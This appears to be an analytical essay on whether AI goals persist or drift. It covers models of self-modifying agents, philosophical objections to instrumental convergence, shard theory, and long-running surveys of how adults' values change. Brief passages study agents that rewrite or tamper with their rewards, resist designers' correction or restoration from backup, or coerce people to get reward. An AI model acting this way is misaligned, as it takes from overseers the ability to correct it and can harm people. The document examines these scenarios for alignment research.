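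In this model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. The function scores every situation from 0 to 1, and later scores count for less. If the discount factor is 0.9, the next step counts for 0.9 times as much as the present one, the step after that for 0.81 times as much, and so on, so the weights add up to 10.

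Their example is an agent with general intelligence that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for good results. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to its goal.
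- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, but predicts that its later self will act on whatever goal it then has.

Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step, or 5 in total. After the agent rewrites itself, it has no reason to play well and will average only 0.1 a step, although it can still make one good move in the step in which it makes the change.

| Agent | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it rewrites its goal | What it does |
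|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts a full point for every step after the change, giving it the highest possible total. The ignorant agent sees no difference, because it wrongly expects to keep playing well. The realistic agent gets 0.5 for its last good move and 0.9 for all the poor ones that follow.

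Everitt and colleagues prove these results in general. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, whatever its original goal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself and might do so by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

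Everitt and colleagues prove that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, but they call this nearly tautological, since that function is what such agents maximise. The work is valuable because it shows how much Omohundro's argument has to assume. A perfect maximiser can still abandon its goal at the first opportunity if it maximises the score it will give itself later.

Miller and colleagues would probably describe the hedonistic agent differently. They discuss a machine that tampers with the internal memory unit recording its progress, and they say its makers were mistaken about its final goal, which was always to maximise the number in the unit. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with rewards from rewriting a utility function, but the same reply seems to apply. Perhaps the chess player only ever wanted high scores and still wants them. The persistence claim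 would then survive, but that wouldn't help someone who had built the machine to play chess.

Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If the designers make a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value will want to modify itself to stop learning. Although the realistic chess player won't rewrite its own goal, the theorem does not rule out its rigging the chess program to hand out rewards.

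The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues hope to relax. In Dennis's summary of the argument, the agent must similarly be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter its utility function. People often can't predict this. The teenager who joins a gang for protection judges the future by his present goals, as Gandhi does, but he expects to stay the person he is now. In the model's terms, he is an ignorant agent, and his later loyalty to the gang is an accident.

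### The timing problem

Everitt and colleagues ask what various agents would do, while a more recent objection concerns what rationality requires of them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that gives up its goal does not, by doing so, fail to take any means required for a goal it has.

Suppose that Anna plans to send $5,000 to the charity on Friday. If she cuts up her only bank card on Monday, she is being irrational, because on Friday she will want to give the money and won't be able to. Suppose instead that she keeps the card but deliberately stops caring about distant children on Monday night. No payment is due on Monday, and when she sends nothing on Friday, she no longer wants to. So at no point does she have the goal and fail to pursue it.

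Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Criticising Anna for giving up a good cause would be criticising her ends. The instrumental convergence thesis, however, is about means. Its defenders want it to apply to agents with almost any goal, including pointless ones, so they can't easily appeal to a rule about which ends an agent ought to keep.

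Other philosophers already thought that a person could satisfy the demands of instrumental reason by dropping an end. Way explains in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that this view, called the wide-scope view, requires a person either to intend the necessary means or not to intend the end. *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a third way to comply, to stop believing that the means are necessary, and reports the objection that these options don't all seem equally rational. The wide-scope view is mainly about people whose intentions and beliefs already clash, so it does not obviously settle whether someone may arrange in advance to lose a goal.

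The natural reply is that Anna is irrational on Monday night. When she decides, she still wants the children to have their nets, and she can see that they won't get them if she stops wanting this. Keeping the goal is a means to achieving it, much as keeping the card is.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to get rid of something it will need later, such as its card, because it will then fail at a goal it still has. They make an exception for the goal itself, because any failure to achieve it would come after the agent had stopped having that goal.

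Critics have answered that irrationality lies in failing to take the necessary means, whether or not the goal is later reached. If Anna cut up her card on Monday and an unexpected benefactor paid for the nets on Friday, she would still have been foolish on Monday. On this view it doesn't matter whose goal it is by Friday. Other critics suspect that the argument works only for something less than an ordinary goal. If Anna really wants the nets to arrive, she wants them to have arrived by Friday, whatever she cares about by then.

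The critics seem to be right about ordinary human goals. It is hard to see how Gandhi could be opposed to killing if his opposition gave him no reason to refuse the pill. But not every possible agent must have goals of that kind. One could build a machine that pursues its current goal but gives no weight to whether it will still have that goal tomorrow, and Southan and colleagues may be right that such a machine makes no mistake in reasoning.

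In discussing the paper, Southan has conceded that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. The paper's claim is only that instrumental rationality does not forbid abandoning one. Southan also accepts that an AI system might preserve its goals for other reasons, for example because it cares about things in a way that resembles how humans do.

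This concession probably matters more than the dispute about irrationality for predicting what a machine will do. If keeping a goal is usually the better way to achieve it, a machine that does whatever best achieves its present goal will usually keep that goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. But Bostrom and Omohundro can't assume that every capable agent will work this way, because that depends on how people build or train it.

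## The view that people are evidence about learned goals only

On a third view, people whose goals change are evidence about machines that also learn their goals, but hardly any evidence about a machine whose programmers have stated its goal in code. This view puts most weight on how Anna came to care about distant children. She picked up that concern from her upbringing, her friends and her experiences, rather than having it written into her brain, and she could not explain in any detail how. Someone who takes this view can agree with Totschnig about some machines and with Omohundro about others.

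### Three ways to replace Anna

Suppose that some engineers want a machine to carry on Anna's work. They could write a planner whose code instructs it to minimise the number of children who die of malaria. They could train a network, rewarding it whenever its decisions save children's lives, until it acts as though it cares about them. Or, with technology that does not exist yet, they could scan Anna's brain at 25 and run a detailed simulation of it, known as a whole brain emulation. The things that change people's goals would affect these machines very differently:

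| Cause of change in people | Planner with a written goal | Network with learned goals | Emulation of Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Change its plans, and may make its goal hard to interpret | Change its plans, and perhaps its goals | As in Anna |
| Pleasant or painful experiences | No effect on the goal | Can change its goals while training continues | As in Anna |
| Wanting approval | Only as a means to the goal | Only if training produced such a want | As in Anna |
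| Hormones and ageing | None | None, unless programmers add an equivalent | Only if the simulation includes them |
| Deliberate choice | Possible if it can edit its code | Possible if it can influence its training | Possible, and probably easier than for Anna |

If the planner learns that many nets go unused, it buys vaccines instead. Ten years of praise or disappointment do not change its objective, because nothing in the program connects its experiences to the text of that objective. It could still lose its goal through a programmer's edit, a hardware fault or the kind of bargain that Miller and colleagues describe. Anna's life is weak evidence about how often those things happen.

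Once the network's training stops, experience can no longer alter its dispositions, although an unfamiliar situation may reveal some that nobody had noticed. Anna, however, keeps learning whether she wants to or not. If the engineers keep training the network while it works, it is more like her, and *Bounded Alignment* warns that such an agent's initial values could change as it learns from a complex environment.

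The emulation is the easiest case. Bostrom calls it "predictability through inheritance": a digital mind made from a human template might inherit that person's motives, and might keep some of them even after enhancements had made it superintelligent. He adds that the copying process or the later enhancements could easily corrupt those motives. The evidence from people would apply to the emulation almost directly, but its speed would matter. Running 100 times as fast as Anna's brain, it would need only about five weeks to live through the ten years over which she changed. Its social life would also be different from hers, since an hour's wait for a friend's reply would feel like four days.

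### How rewards might build values

The fullest case for treating trained networks like people comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A shard is an influence on someone's decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre. Through a process called credit assignment, the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard, which inclines them to see friends when the chance comes up.

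On this theory, Anna at 25 had separate shards rather than a single ranking of every possible outcome. One might have become active when she read about malaria and another when she was with her donor friends. Value drift happens when new rewards substantially change the balance among the shards that are active in everyday situations. Her daughter's first months might quickly build a very strong shard, active at almost every hour of the day. That shard could outweigh her old concern for distant children in nearly every decision about money, even if the old concern had not weakened at all.

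The same could happen to a machine. *Value drift threat models* imagines an AI with a thousand learned desires, one of which matches human interests exactly. It argues that people would still be unsafe, because the desires had to fit together in a way that once scored well on the training measure. The one good desire might have as little influence as Anna's concern for distant children.

Shards also influence what a person learns next, because they affect what the person does and so which rewards follow. In one of Turner's examples, an atheist starts dating a religious man and wants to please him. She tells herself that going to his church would be respectful and interesting. She enjoys it, and the enjoyment builds a religious value that she would have refused to adopt outright.

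An existing value can also prevent a change. The forum post *peligrietzer's shortform* describes a student trying ketamine before studying mathematics. The drug directly reinforces the habit, but the student also learns what the habit would do to their studies. Because they already care a lot about studying, they end up more opposed to taking ketamine beforehand than they were before. So an agent may be able to try new things fairly freely without picking up a new goal each time.

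AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Pope, introduces shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Turner and Pope argue that genes set up a learning process with fairly crude rewards, and that a person comes to love their brother through experience, not because genes directly specify that love. If they are right, a training run should be compared to one person's life rather than to the evolution of the species.

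Defenders of this view also argue that people are the best evidence about how an intelligent agent comes to care about anything. Some people love diamonds, so some real process must have produced that love, and researchers can look for it. A blueprint for a diamond-loving machine, by contrast, might not work. Critics reply that whatever makes people care about each other may not carry over to much more powerful agents. Defenders answer that the principles of bird flight also work for aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can.

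The argument is about mechanisms, and Turner says he does not want to extrapolate directly from how people turn out to how machines will. If a survey found that 40% of donors stopped donating within ten years, he would want to know why they stopped and whether the same process operates in a neural network. He would not conclude that 40% of machines would drift from their goals.

It isn't clear that shard theory has the human mechanism right. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but objects that it neglects top-down influences. These may make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a man who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book stops eating meat at home, in restaurants and at his mother's house, without needing a separate reward in each place.

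In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that people should distrust their values because of how evolution produced them. These arguments recommend drastic changes to human values, and Dale and Saad think that they, and perhaps other philosophical arguments, could drastically change an AI's values too. This is closer to Totschnig's picture, in which understanding changes goals, than to one in which only rewards change them.

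### Learning facts and learning desires

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, distinguishes more sharply between understanding and wanting. Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, studies a hypothetical "brain-like AGI" that would learn roughly as the brain does. He thinks the brain constantly runs two learning algorithms, one that learns about the world and finds good plans, and another that updates desires in response to rewards. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone new knowledge but leaves their desires the same, while trying a new activity and loving it creates a new desire. Depression can make activities that a person used to enjoy unpleasant, until the person no longer wants to do them.

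If Byrnes is right, a brain-like machine could learn an enormous amount without changing its goals, provided its programmers had switched off the second algorithm. People can't do this, at least not at will, but human compassion may already work a little like this. He suggests that the brain updates its model for detecting other people only when people are present. Otherwise the model keeps working but doesn't change, so most people don't unlearn compassion by spending time alone.

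If the updates are switched off, desires that once pointed at the right things may come to point at something else, because the machine will learn new concepts and the world will change. But if the updates stay on, the machine's desires will fit its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. For example, a machine rewarded for positive human feedback might kidnap people's families to make them give it.

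In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a related "value drift dilemma". If programmers lock in none of a machine's values, nobody can predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they lock some in, they rule out moral growth and build something brittle. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards leaving values open, partly because humanity has always lived that way. He also hopes the machine would use foresight to preserve the values that mattered to it.

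Byrnes considers the argument for goal preservation very strong but not airtight, because people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser. He admits that a cynic might call this a rationalization of something they had no choice about. Even so, the example suggests that an intelligent agent with plans for the distant future can also have desires that lead it to welcome some changes in what it wants.

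A brain-like machine would not necessarily want what people want. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to a reward function based mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A programmer could give such a machine any reward function. He also warns against drawing conclusions about brain-like AGI from language models, which he considers a profoundly different class of algorithm because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. Language models would differ from people in the same way. This difference presumably shrinks as developers train language models more with rewards, but evidence from people may still not apply to all learned goals.

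### A tight cluster of minds

Bostrom says the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because people are used to comparing humans with each other. Their brains were nearly identical in structure, and they were close together in the space of all possible minds. He thinks an AI could have less in common with people than even an alien would, because evolution would probably have given the alien some concern with food, injury or offspring.

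This is a good reason not to generalize from people to every possible mind, but a weaker reason to ignore people when predicting a machine close to the cluster. The emulation of Anna starts out inside it, a brain-like AGI might be fairly near, and the planner is far away. Goal changes are also harder to recognise in minds far from the cluster. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that people find it harder to predict how alien motives will apply in a given case. Observers might therefore think that a machine's goal had changed when it was only pursuing the same strange goal in a new situation.

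How near a machine is to the human case depends on particular differences, and these don't all support the same conclusion. People have poor access to their own goals, for instance. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) proposes reward as the source of evidence about one's own values. A woman might have to become a lawyer and hate it to learn that she never wanted to be one. The planner's readable objective favours persistence, but a network might have no better access to its goals than the lawyer had to hers. Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI could have millions of unlabelled entries in its model of the world, which would keep changing as it ran. Easily edited code would help a machine that wanted to keep its goals, but also one that wanted to change them.

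Copying and backup also favour persistence, with some complications. Engineers could restore a network from an old copy, but nobody can restore Anna to the age of 25. However, a machine that has already changed will judge the restoration by its new goals and may well resist it, so somebody else needs to hold the backup. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the machine, each with a 1% chance of losing its goal in a year. If they learn separately, about ten will lose it, so the goal will almost certainly survive in some copies and be lost in others. If they all receive the same updates, there may instead be a 1% chance that they all lose it at once. Bostrom also imagines software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate people. Individual life histories, which make up the human record, would not mean much among such agents.

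Machines are probably more stable than people because they have no hormones or bodily ageing. Puberty changes what people want without giving them any new reason to want it, and nothing similar has to happen to a computer. Programmers could add virtual hormonal signals if intelligence turned out to need them, as Byrnes notes, but they could still leave out the ageing. But the body also gives people some wants that stay much the same for life, such as wanting to eat when hungry. A machine whose rewards all came from human instructions that change over time would have no equivalent.

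It is harder to say whether dependence on a social group makes people's goals more or less stable. Anna's donor friends may have kept her giving for years, and moving away from them may have ended it. A machine that didn't care about approval would not change its goals to fit in with new friends, but it would also have no old friends to help keep its goals stable. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes weighs whether people stay decent only because others might catch them misbehaving. People do become irrational or behave badly in isolation or with unchecked power, but he cites Lee Kuan Yew as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years with plenty of power. He concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences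 in power, though not automatically.

The last difference is that an outside party trains the machine. Parents and advertisers try to influence what people want, but they can't rewrite a person's innate rewards. Byrnes remarks that programmers could choose whom an AGI admires, while parents can't stop their teenagers from admiring terrible people. Developers could also retrain a network every month or freeze it permanently. A machine's goals might therefore change much more often than a person's or not at all, depending more on the developer's plans than on anything in human psychology.

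### When a written goal needs interpreting

The planner's objective mentions children, deaths and malaria. Some part of the planner has to decide what these words refer to, and in any capable machine that part will probably have learned its concepts from data. If those concepts shift, the goal may shift too, as in Totschnig's paper clip example. So perhaps every capable machine has learned goals, and the evidence from human value change is relevant to all of them.

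Byrnes faced a version of this problem in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), which suggests that programmers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained machine and turn it into a very strong desire. To choose the right goal at the start, they would have to tell this concept apart from the concept of someone saying the words "human flourishing". Even with the right goal, the machine might later try to persuade itself that flourishing was just another word for hydrogen. Byrnes thinks it would refuse, as Gandhi refuses the pill. If Byrnes thinks the moon is wonderful and a villain threatens to blow it up, he won't make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling.

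This reply works for changes that the machine can see coming, but a concept can also shift gradually without the machine making a choice. A better reply is that the objection brings in only one of the human causes of change. The planner could become confused about what counts as a child, but having a daughter, wanting to impress new friends or growing old still could not make it lose interest in children. The relevant people are those whose picture of the world collapsed, such as the nun who stopped believing in God, and even they may be a poor guide. Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who doubts that losing one's faith is such a severe crisis, since a world of people and things without God is not very different from the same world with God. The nun can still tell what a person is, whereas a machine that came to describe the world entirely in terms of microscopic particles would have to work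 out which of them made up children.

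## How far adults' values move in long-running surveys

Few people's picture of the world collapses as the nun's did. Most of what researchers know about how ordinary adults' values change comes from panel surveys, in which they ask the same people the same questions over many years. The longest panels on values like those in Schwartz's theory run for eight to 26 years. Most adults in them keep roughly the same position relative to other people, while the averages move slowly, mainly before age 40.

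### Separating change from noise

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave Schwartz's portrait questionnaire to 270 Italians aged 20 to 28, and repeated it four and eight years later (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, 2016). Averaged over the ten values, the rank-order correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. These correlations are fairly high for people in their twenties, who often change jobs, partners and cities, and the true correlations are probably higher.

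A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the spread in its scores that comes from real differences between people and not from noise, such as misread questions or bad moods. Noise on one date has nothing to do with noise on another, so it widens the spread on both dates without adding to the agreement between them. This makes the correlation too low. The standard correction is:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at first date × reliability at second date)

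If the reliability is 0.80 on both dates, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is also 0.80, and the corrected correlation is 0.69 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.86. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that about 74 of every 100 people in the top half on some value would still be there four years later. With a correlation of 0.86, about 83 would be.

Estimates of how far adults' values move depend heavily on the reliability of the questionnaire, which researchers usually estimate by giving it to the same people twice within a few weeks. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual correlation over a month at around 0.90. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) gives an average of 0.75 over six weeks.

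| Reliability on both dates | 0.69 becomes | 0.77 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

No correlation can exceed 1, so the assumed value of 0.75 is probably too low for the Italian sample. Under either of the other assumptions, some Italians changed position relative to the rest of the sample, but few moved far.

### Twelve years in the Netherlands

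Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, studied 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 in 2008, who rated Rokeach's values in all seven rounds of a survey up to 2020. The researchers sorted the items into nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition. The average correlation was 0.53 between one round and the next, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020.

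These figures are much lower than the Italian ones, but most of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise, or moods and worries that pass within months. The rounds were between one and three years apart, and the length of the gap made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.532 from 2008 to 2009 and 0.525 from 2017 to 2020. If people had been steadily changing rank, their order should have changed more over three years than over one. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 to correct for this short-term variation gives about 0.83 for the whole 12 years.

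Another common estimate of reliability is how well the items for one value agree with each other on a single day. For benevolence this is 0.78, and dividing the 12-year correlation of 0.45 by it gives only 0.58. Dividing by the correlation for benevolence over the first year, 0.57, gives 0.79. The two methods differ when, for example, a man's friends have just let him down and he marks all the benevolence items lower that month. The single-day method treats his answers as accurate, while the year-to-year method treats them as noise. A final goal that comes back within a year has hardly been lost, so the higher estimate seems the better guide here, although it also hides any lasting change during the first year.

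Values changed most among the young. For people born after 1979, who were 21 on average at the start, the uncorrected 12-year correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for those born between 1946 and 1964. The youngest group had only 106 people, so its figure is rough, but it fits with other work on the young. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* (2025), correlations over just three years ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. In the oldest Dutch generation, the 12-year correlation was also lower, at 0.40. Leijen and colleagues suggest that thoughts of death may alter what old people value, or that cognitive decline may make some of them answer less reliably.

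Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with that person's ranking in 2020, which is closer to the question about Anna. The average correlation was 0.61, and a quarter of the people had a correlation below 0.47. The extremes were 1.00 (exactly the same order) and −0.97 (an almost complete reversal).

This measure overstates people's consistency, because nearly everyone ranks kindness to friends above social recognition. Even someone who copied a stranger's answers in 2020 would probably have got a positive score. The study of adolescents accounts for this by also looking at how each teenager's ranking differed from the typical one. The average correlation was 0.66 for whole rankings, but only 0.45 for those differences.

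### Age, generation and the times

Researchers who survey people of all ages at one time find a fairly consistent pattern. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compares the values of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Older people care more about conservation and less about openness to change. They also care more about self-transcendence and less about self-enhancement, but these differences are smaller.

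It does not follow that people change in this way as they age. A 70-year-old in 2020 also belongs to the generation of 1950, and may have cared about tradition at 20. Following the same people helps, but it brings in the effects of events during the survey. Suppose a panel produced these invented scores for security:

| | 2008 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1950 | 4.4 (aged 58) | 4.6 (aged 68) |
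| Born in 1970 | 4.0 (aged 38) | 4.2 (aged 48) |

Two accounts fit all four numbers exactly. In one, security rises by 0.02 with every year of age and nothing else affects it. In the other, ageing has no effect, events raised everyone's score by 0.02 a year, and each generation starts out 0.02 lower for every year later it was born. A bigger sample would not show which is right, because a person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Researchers have to add an assumption, for example that ageing stops changing people's values at about 25. Any difference between older adults must then come from their generation or from events.

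When generations change at different rates over the same years, an event that affected everyone equally cannot explain the difference. Leijen and colleagues found such differences for most values. Among the youngest Dutch people, stimulation fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale over 12 years, power fell by slightly less, and security rose by about a third of a point. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction rose by smaller amounts. The changes were smaller in each older generation and negligible in the oldest.

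By contrast, the young valued hedonism far more than the old did, but no generation's score changed over the 12 years. This suggests that later generations grew up valuing pleasure more and that ageing had little effect. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, the large one-date comparison, attributes the lower openness of older people mainly to hedonism, so at least part of that difference may reflect generation rather than age.

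Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the same Dutch panel. Leijen and colleagues had kept only people who answered every time, about 24% of those who started, and people who stay in a survey for 12 years may have unusual values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered the values questions at least once, 10,860 people in all. They split them into ten generations instead of four, and could compare people from different generations who joined the panel at the same age. To limit the effect of events, they adjusted for unemployment and economic growth and left out 2020, when the pandemic began. Their results agree only partly with the earlier ones:

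| Value | Leijen and colleagues | Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Rose, except in the oldest generation | Rose |
| Benevolence | Rose in the youngest generation | Rose in the young, fell in the old |
| Conformity | No change | Rose in the young, fell in the old |
| Self-direction | Rose, except in the oldest generation | No change on average |
| Stimulation | Fell, except in the oldest generation | Fell, mainly in the young |
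| Hedonism | No change | Rose slightly |
| Achievement | No change | Fell, mainly in the young |

The studies may disagree partly because they sort Rokeach's items differently. For example, Leijen and colleagues count "freedom" under self-direction and "wisdom" under universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu do the reverse. Small average changes are evidently sensitive to such choices. Even universalism, which rose fastest in the reanalysis, gained only about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over 11 years.

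Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in their data is within individuals rather than between them. That figure overstates how much people's values change, because it includes the slightly different answers a person would give each time even if their values never changed. Individual trends over time account for only 1% to 2% of the variation.

Comparing people of different ages can even show the opposite direction of change from following the same people over time. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. People's priorities were highly stable, except for conservation values among women, where stability peaked at 50. Older people valued conservation more than younger people did. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu note that individuals in this survey valued conservation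 less over the three years, and that the decline was steeper among older people. Average ratings of the other three groups of values also fell, so people may just have started giving lower ratings overall. Both Dutch analyses avoid this problem by subtracting a person's average rating from each score, which then shows how much the person values something relative to everything else.

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, likewise found small changes that rarely matched theory or the one-date comparisons. The best-supported trend is probably a modest shift from self-interest towards other people during early and middle adulthood. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues found the same shift in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (2019), which used different questionnaires to survey 864 American adults up to four times, about a year apart. Materialism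 and the unrestrained pursuit of self-interest declined, while people's rank order on values was nearly as stable as on personality traits.

Thalmayer and colleagues suggest that families, workplaces and religious traditions encourage concern for others. That differs from people working out by reflection that it is better, so the change is less encouraging than it might seem to someone who hopes that minds improve their goals. The Dutch data also give little sign that more educated people change faster, since Leijen and colleagues found that higher education made a clear difference to the rate of change for only one value, security. This is a crude test of the claim that intelligence causes goals to change, because education is not the same as intelligence, and graduates who moved in opposite directions would cancel each other out.

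### German peace activists

Unlike most people in these panels, the group Smallenbroek and colleagues studied had a special commitment to some of the values they rated. In 1985, researchers in West Berlin began surveying young people in West Germany about the nuclear threat, often distributing the questionnaires through teachers and campaigners. Those who kept replying were mostly well-educated activists and sympathisers of the peace movement. The researchers added questions about values in 1999, when the participants were 28 on average. The main analysis covers the 242 people who gave enough answers between then and 2017.

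At 28 the activists rated self-transcendence far above the other groups of values. Their average rating for it, on a scale from 0 to 8, rose slightly over the 18 years, from 6.19 to 6.41. Conservation, which here meant social order, politeness and respect for tradition, rose more, from 4.67 to 5.16. Self-enhancement fell by 0.2. Openness to change dipped by about 0.2 in their thirties and then recovered completely, so a survey that stopped after ten years would have shown a decline. These averages give no sign that the activists gave up on helping others as they grew older.

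For comparison, Smallenbroek and colleagues studied 7,833 people of similar ages from a representative German panel that ran from 1990 to 2016. Self-transcendence rose in this group too, by 0.15 on a four-point scale, and self-enhancement fell. Openness fell by about 0.4 and did not recover. Conservation rose by about 0.4, but the survey's measure of it was how much people wanted a happy relationship and children. Many people start to want these things more between 21 and 45 without becoming more attached to tradition. Most of the changes happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. Self-enhancement began to fall later among graduates than among non-graduates, but both groups ended at almost the same level.

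The activists' rank order on self-transcendence was not much steadier than other people's. Their correlations over gaps of three and a half years ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.49 and 0.56 over two four-year gaps in the general population. The questionnaires differ, so a small advantage for the activists would be hard to confirm. The activists' stable averages may also partly reflect who stayed in the study. Of the 3,499 young people who filled in the first questionnaire, 1,492 left an address, and someone who had stopped caring about peace would have had less reason to keep answering letters about it.

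### Why opposed values move apart

Bardi and colleagues asked whether opposing values in Schwartz's circle change in opposite directions, so that someone who comes to care more about obedience also comes to care less about independence.

They give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable, so that the employee must choose between conformity and self-direction. If both values have recently become more important to the employee, every such request will be painful, and so will judging a colleague who complies. After enough of these conflicts, one of the values is likely to become less important. Conformity and security usually lead to the same choice, so both can become more important without causing such conflicts.

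Bardi and colleagues tested this on four groups: 811 school students over nine months, 129 British university students over a year, 119 more over three months, and 135 Australian adults over two years. They calculated how much each of a person's values had changed and checked which changes went together. In all four groups the pattern resembled Schwartz's circle, with a few exceptions. For instance, students in the three-month group who came to care more about excitement tended to care less about pleasure, although the two values are neighbours on the circle.

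Part of this could be an artefact, because in three of the groups the researchers subtracted each person's average rating, which forces the gains and losses to balance. If ten values varied equally and at random, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.11 between changes in any two values. But it would affect neighbouring values as much as opposite ones, so it could not explain why the losses fall mainly on the opposite side of the circle. Vecchione and colleagues found the same pattern in their Italian sample, and Murcia-Álvarez and co-authors' 2026 review of 45 papers reports it for children and young adolescents.

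The result is good evidence that the movements are not just noise, since careless answers would not line up with the circle, but it doesn't show that the movements last. Bardi and colleagues questioned people only twice, and they mention a study in which security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to its earlier level. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* describes a similar pattern, in which power and pleasure became more important to the astronauts and then less so, while benevolence became less important and then recovered.

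In the Australian group, Bardi and colleagues also scored the upheaval in people's lives on a scale that gives 100 points for the death of a spouse and 20 for a change of school. People with higher scores tended to change their values more (a correlation of 0.25). Once the researchers allowed for these events, age made only a marginal difference. The direction of change was unpredictable. For example, people who had been through more upheaval changed more in their attachment to tradition, but some became more traditional and others less. Bardi and colleagues speculate that a shock might lead people either toward God or away from him.

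### Terminal and instrumental values in midlife

If people keep wanting the same things for their own sake but change their minds about how to get them, their terminal values should be steadier than their instrumental ones. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) tested a version of this idea in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*. They analysed nine yearly surveys of 79 Americans whose average age was 45 at the start. Participants rated nine terminal values, including self-respect, security, and fun and enjoyment. They also answered questions about how much they valued leisure, which the researchers treated as an instrumental value.

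Neither kind of value showed a trend over the nine years. A typical person's ratings of the terminal values varied by less than one point on a nine-point scale. The researchers also estimated how strongly each year's answers were related to the previous year's. The figures were between 0.13 and 0.23 for the terminal values and 0.18 for leisure, so the terminal values were no steadier than leisure by this measure. These figures cannot be compared with the Italian 0.69 because they come from a model that already accounts for lasting differences between people. They mainly reflect whether an unusually high or low answer carries over into the following year.

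Stockard's participants reported an average of four or five major events a year, such as deaths, births and job losses, but no individual measure of these events predicted changes in their values. This conflicts with the Australian result. Neither finding is conclusive, because both samples are small and Stockard's participants were mostly well-educated people who had volunteered for a long study of leisure.

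The comparison is also weak evidence about final goals, because leisure is a poor example of something people want only as a means. Many people want free time for its own sake, and "fun and enjoyment" is on the list of terminal values. A better test, which none of the long panels has run, would be to ask each participant what they wanted and why, and then track the two answers separately.

### What the scores leave out

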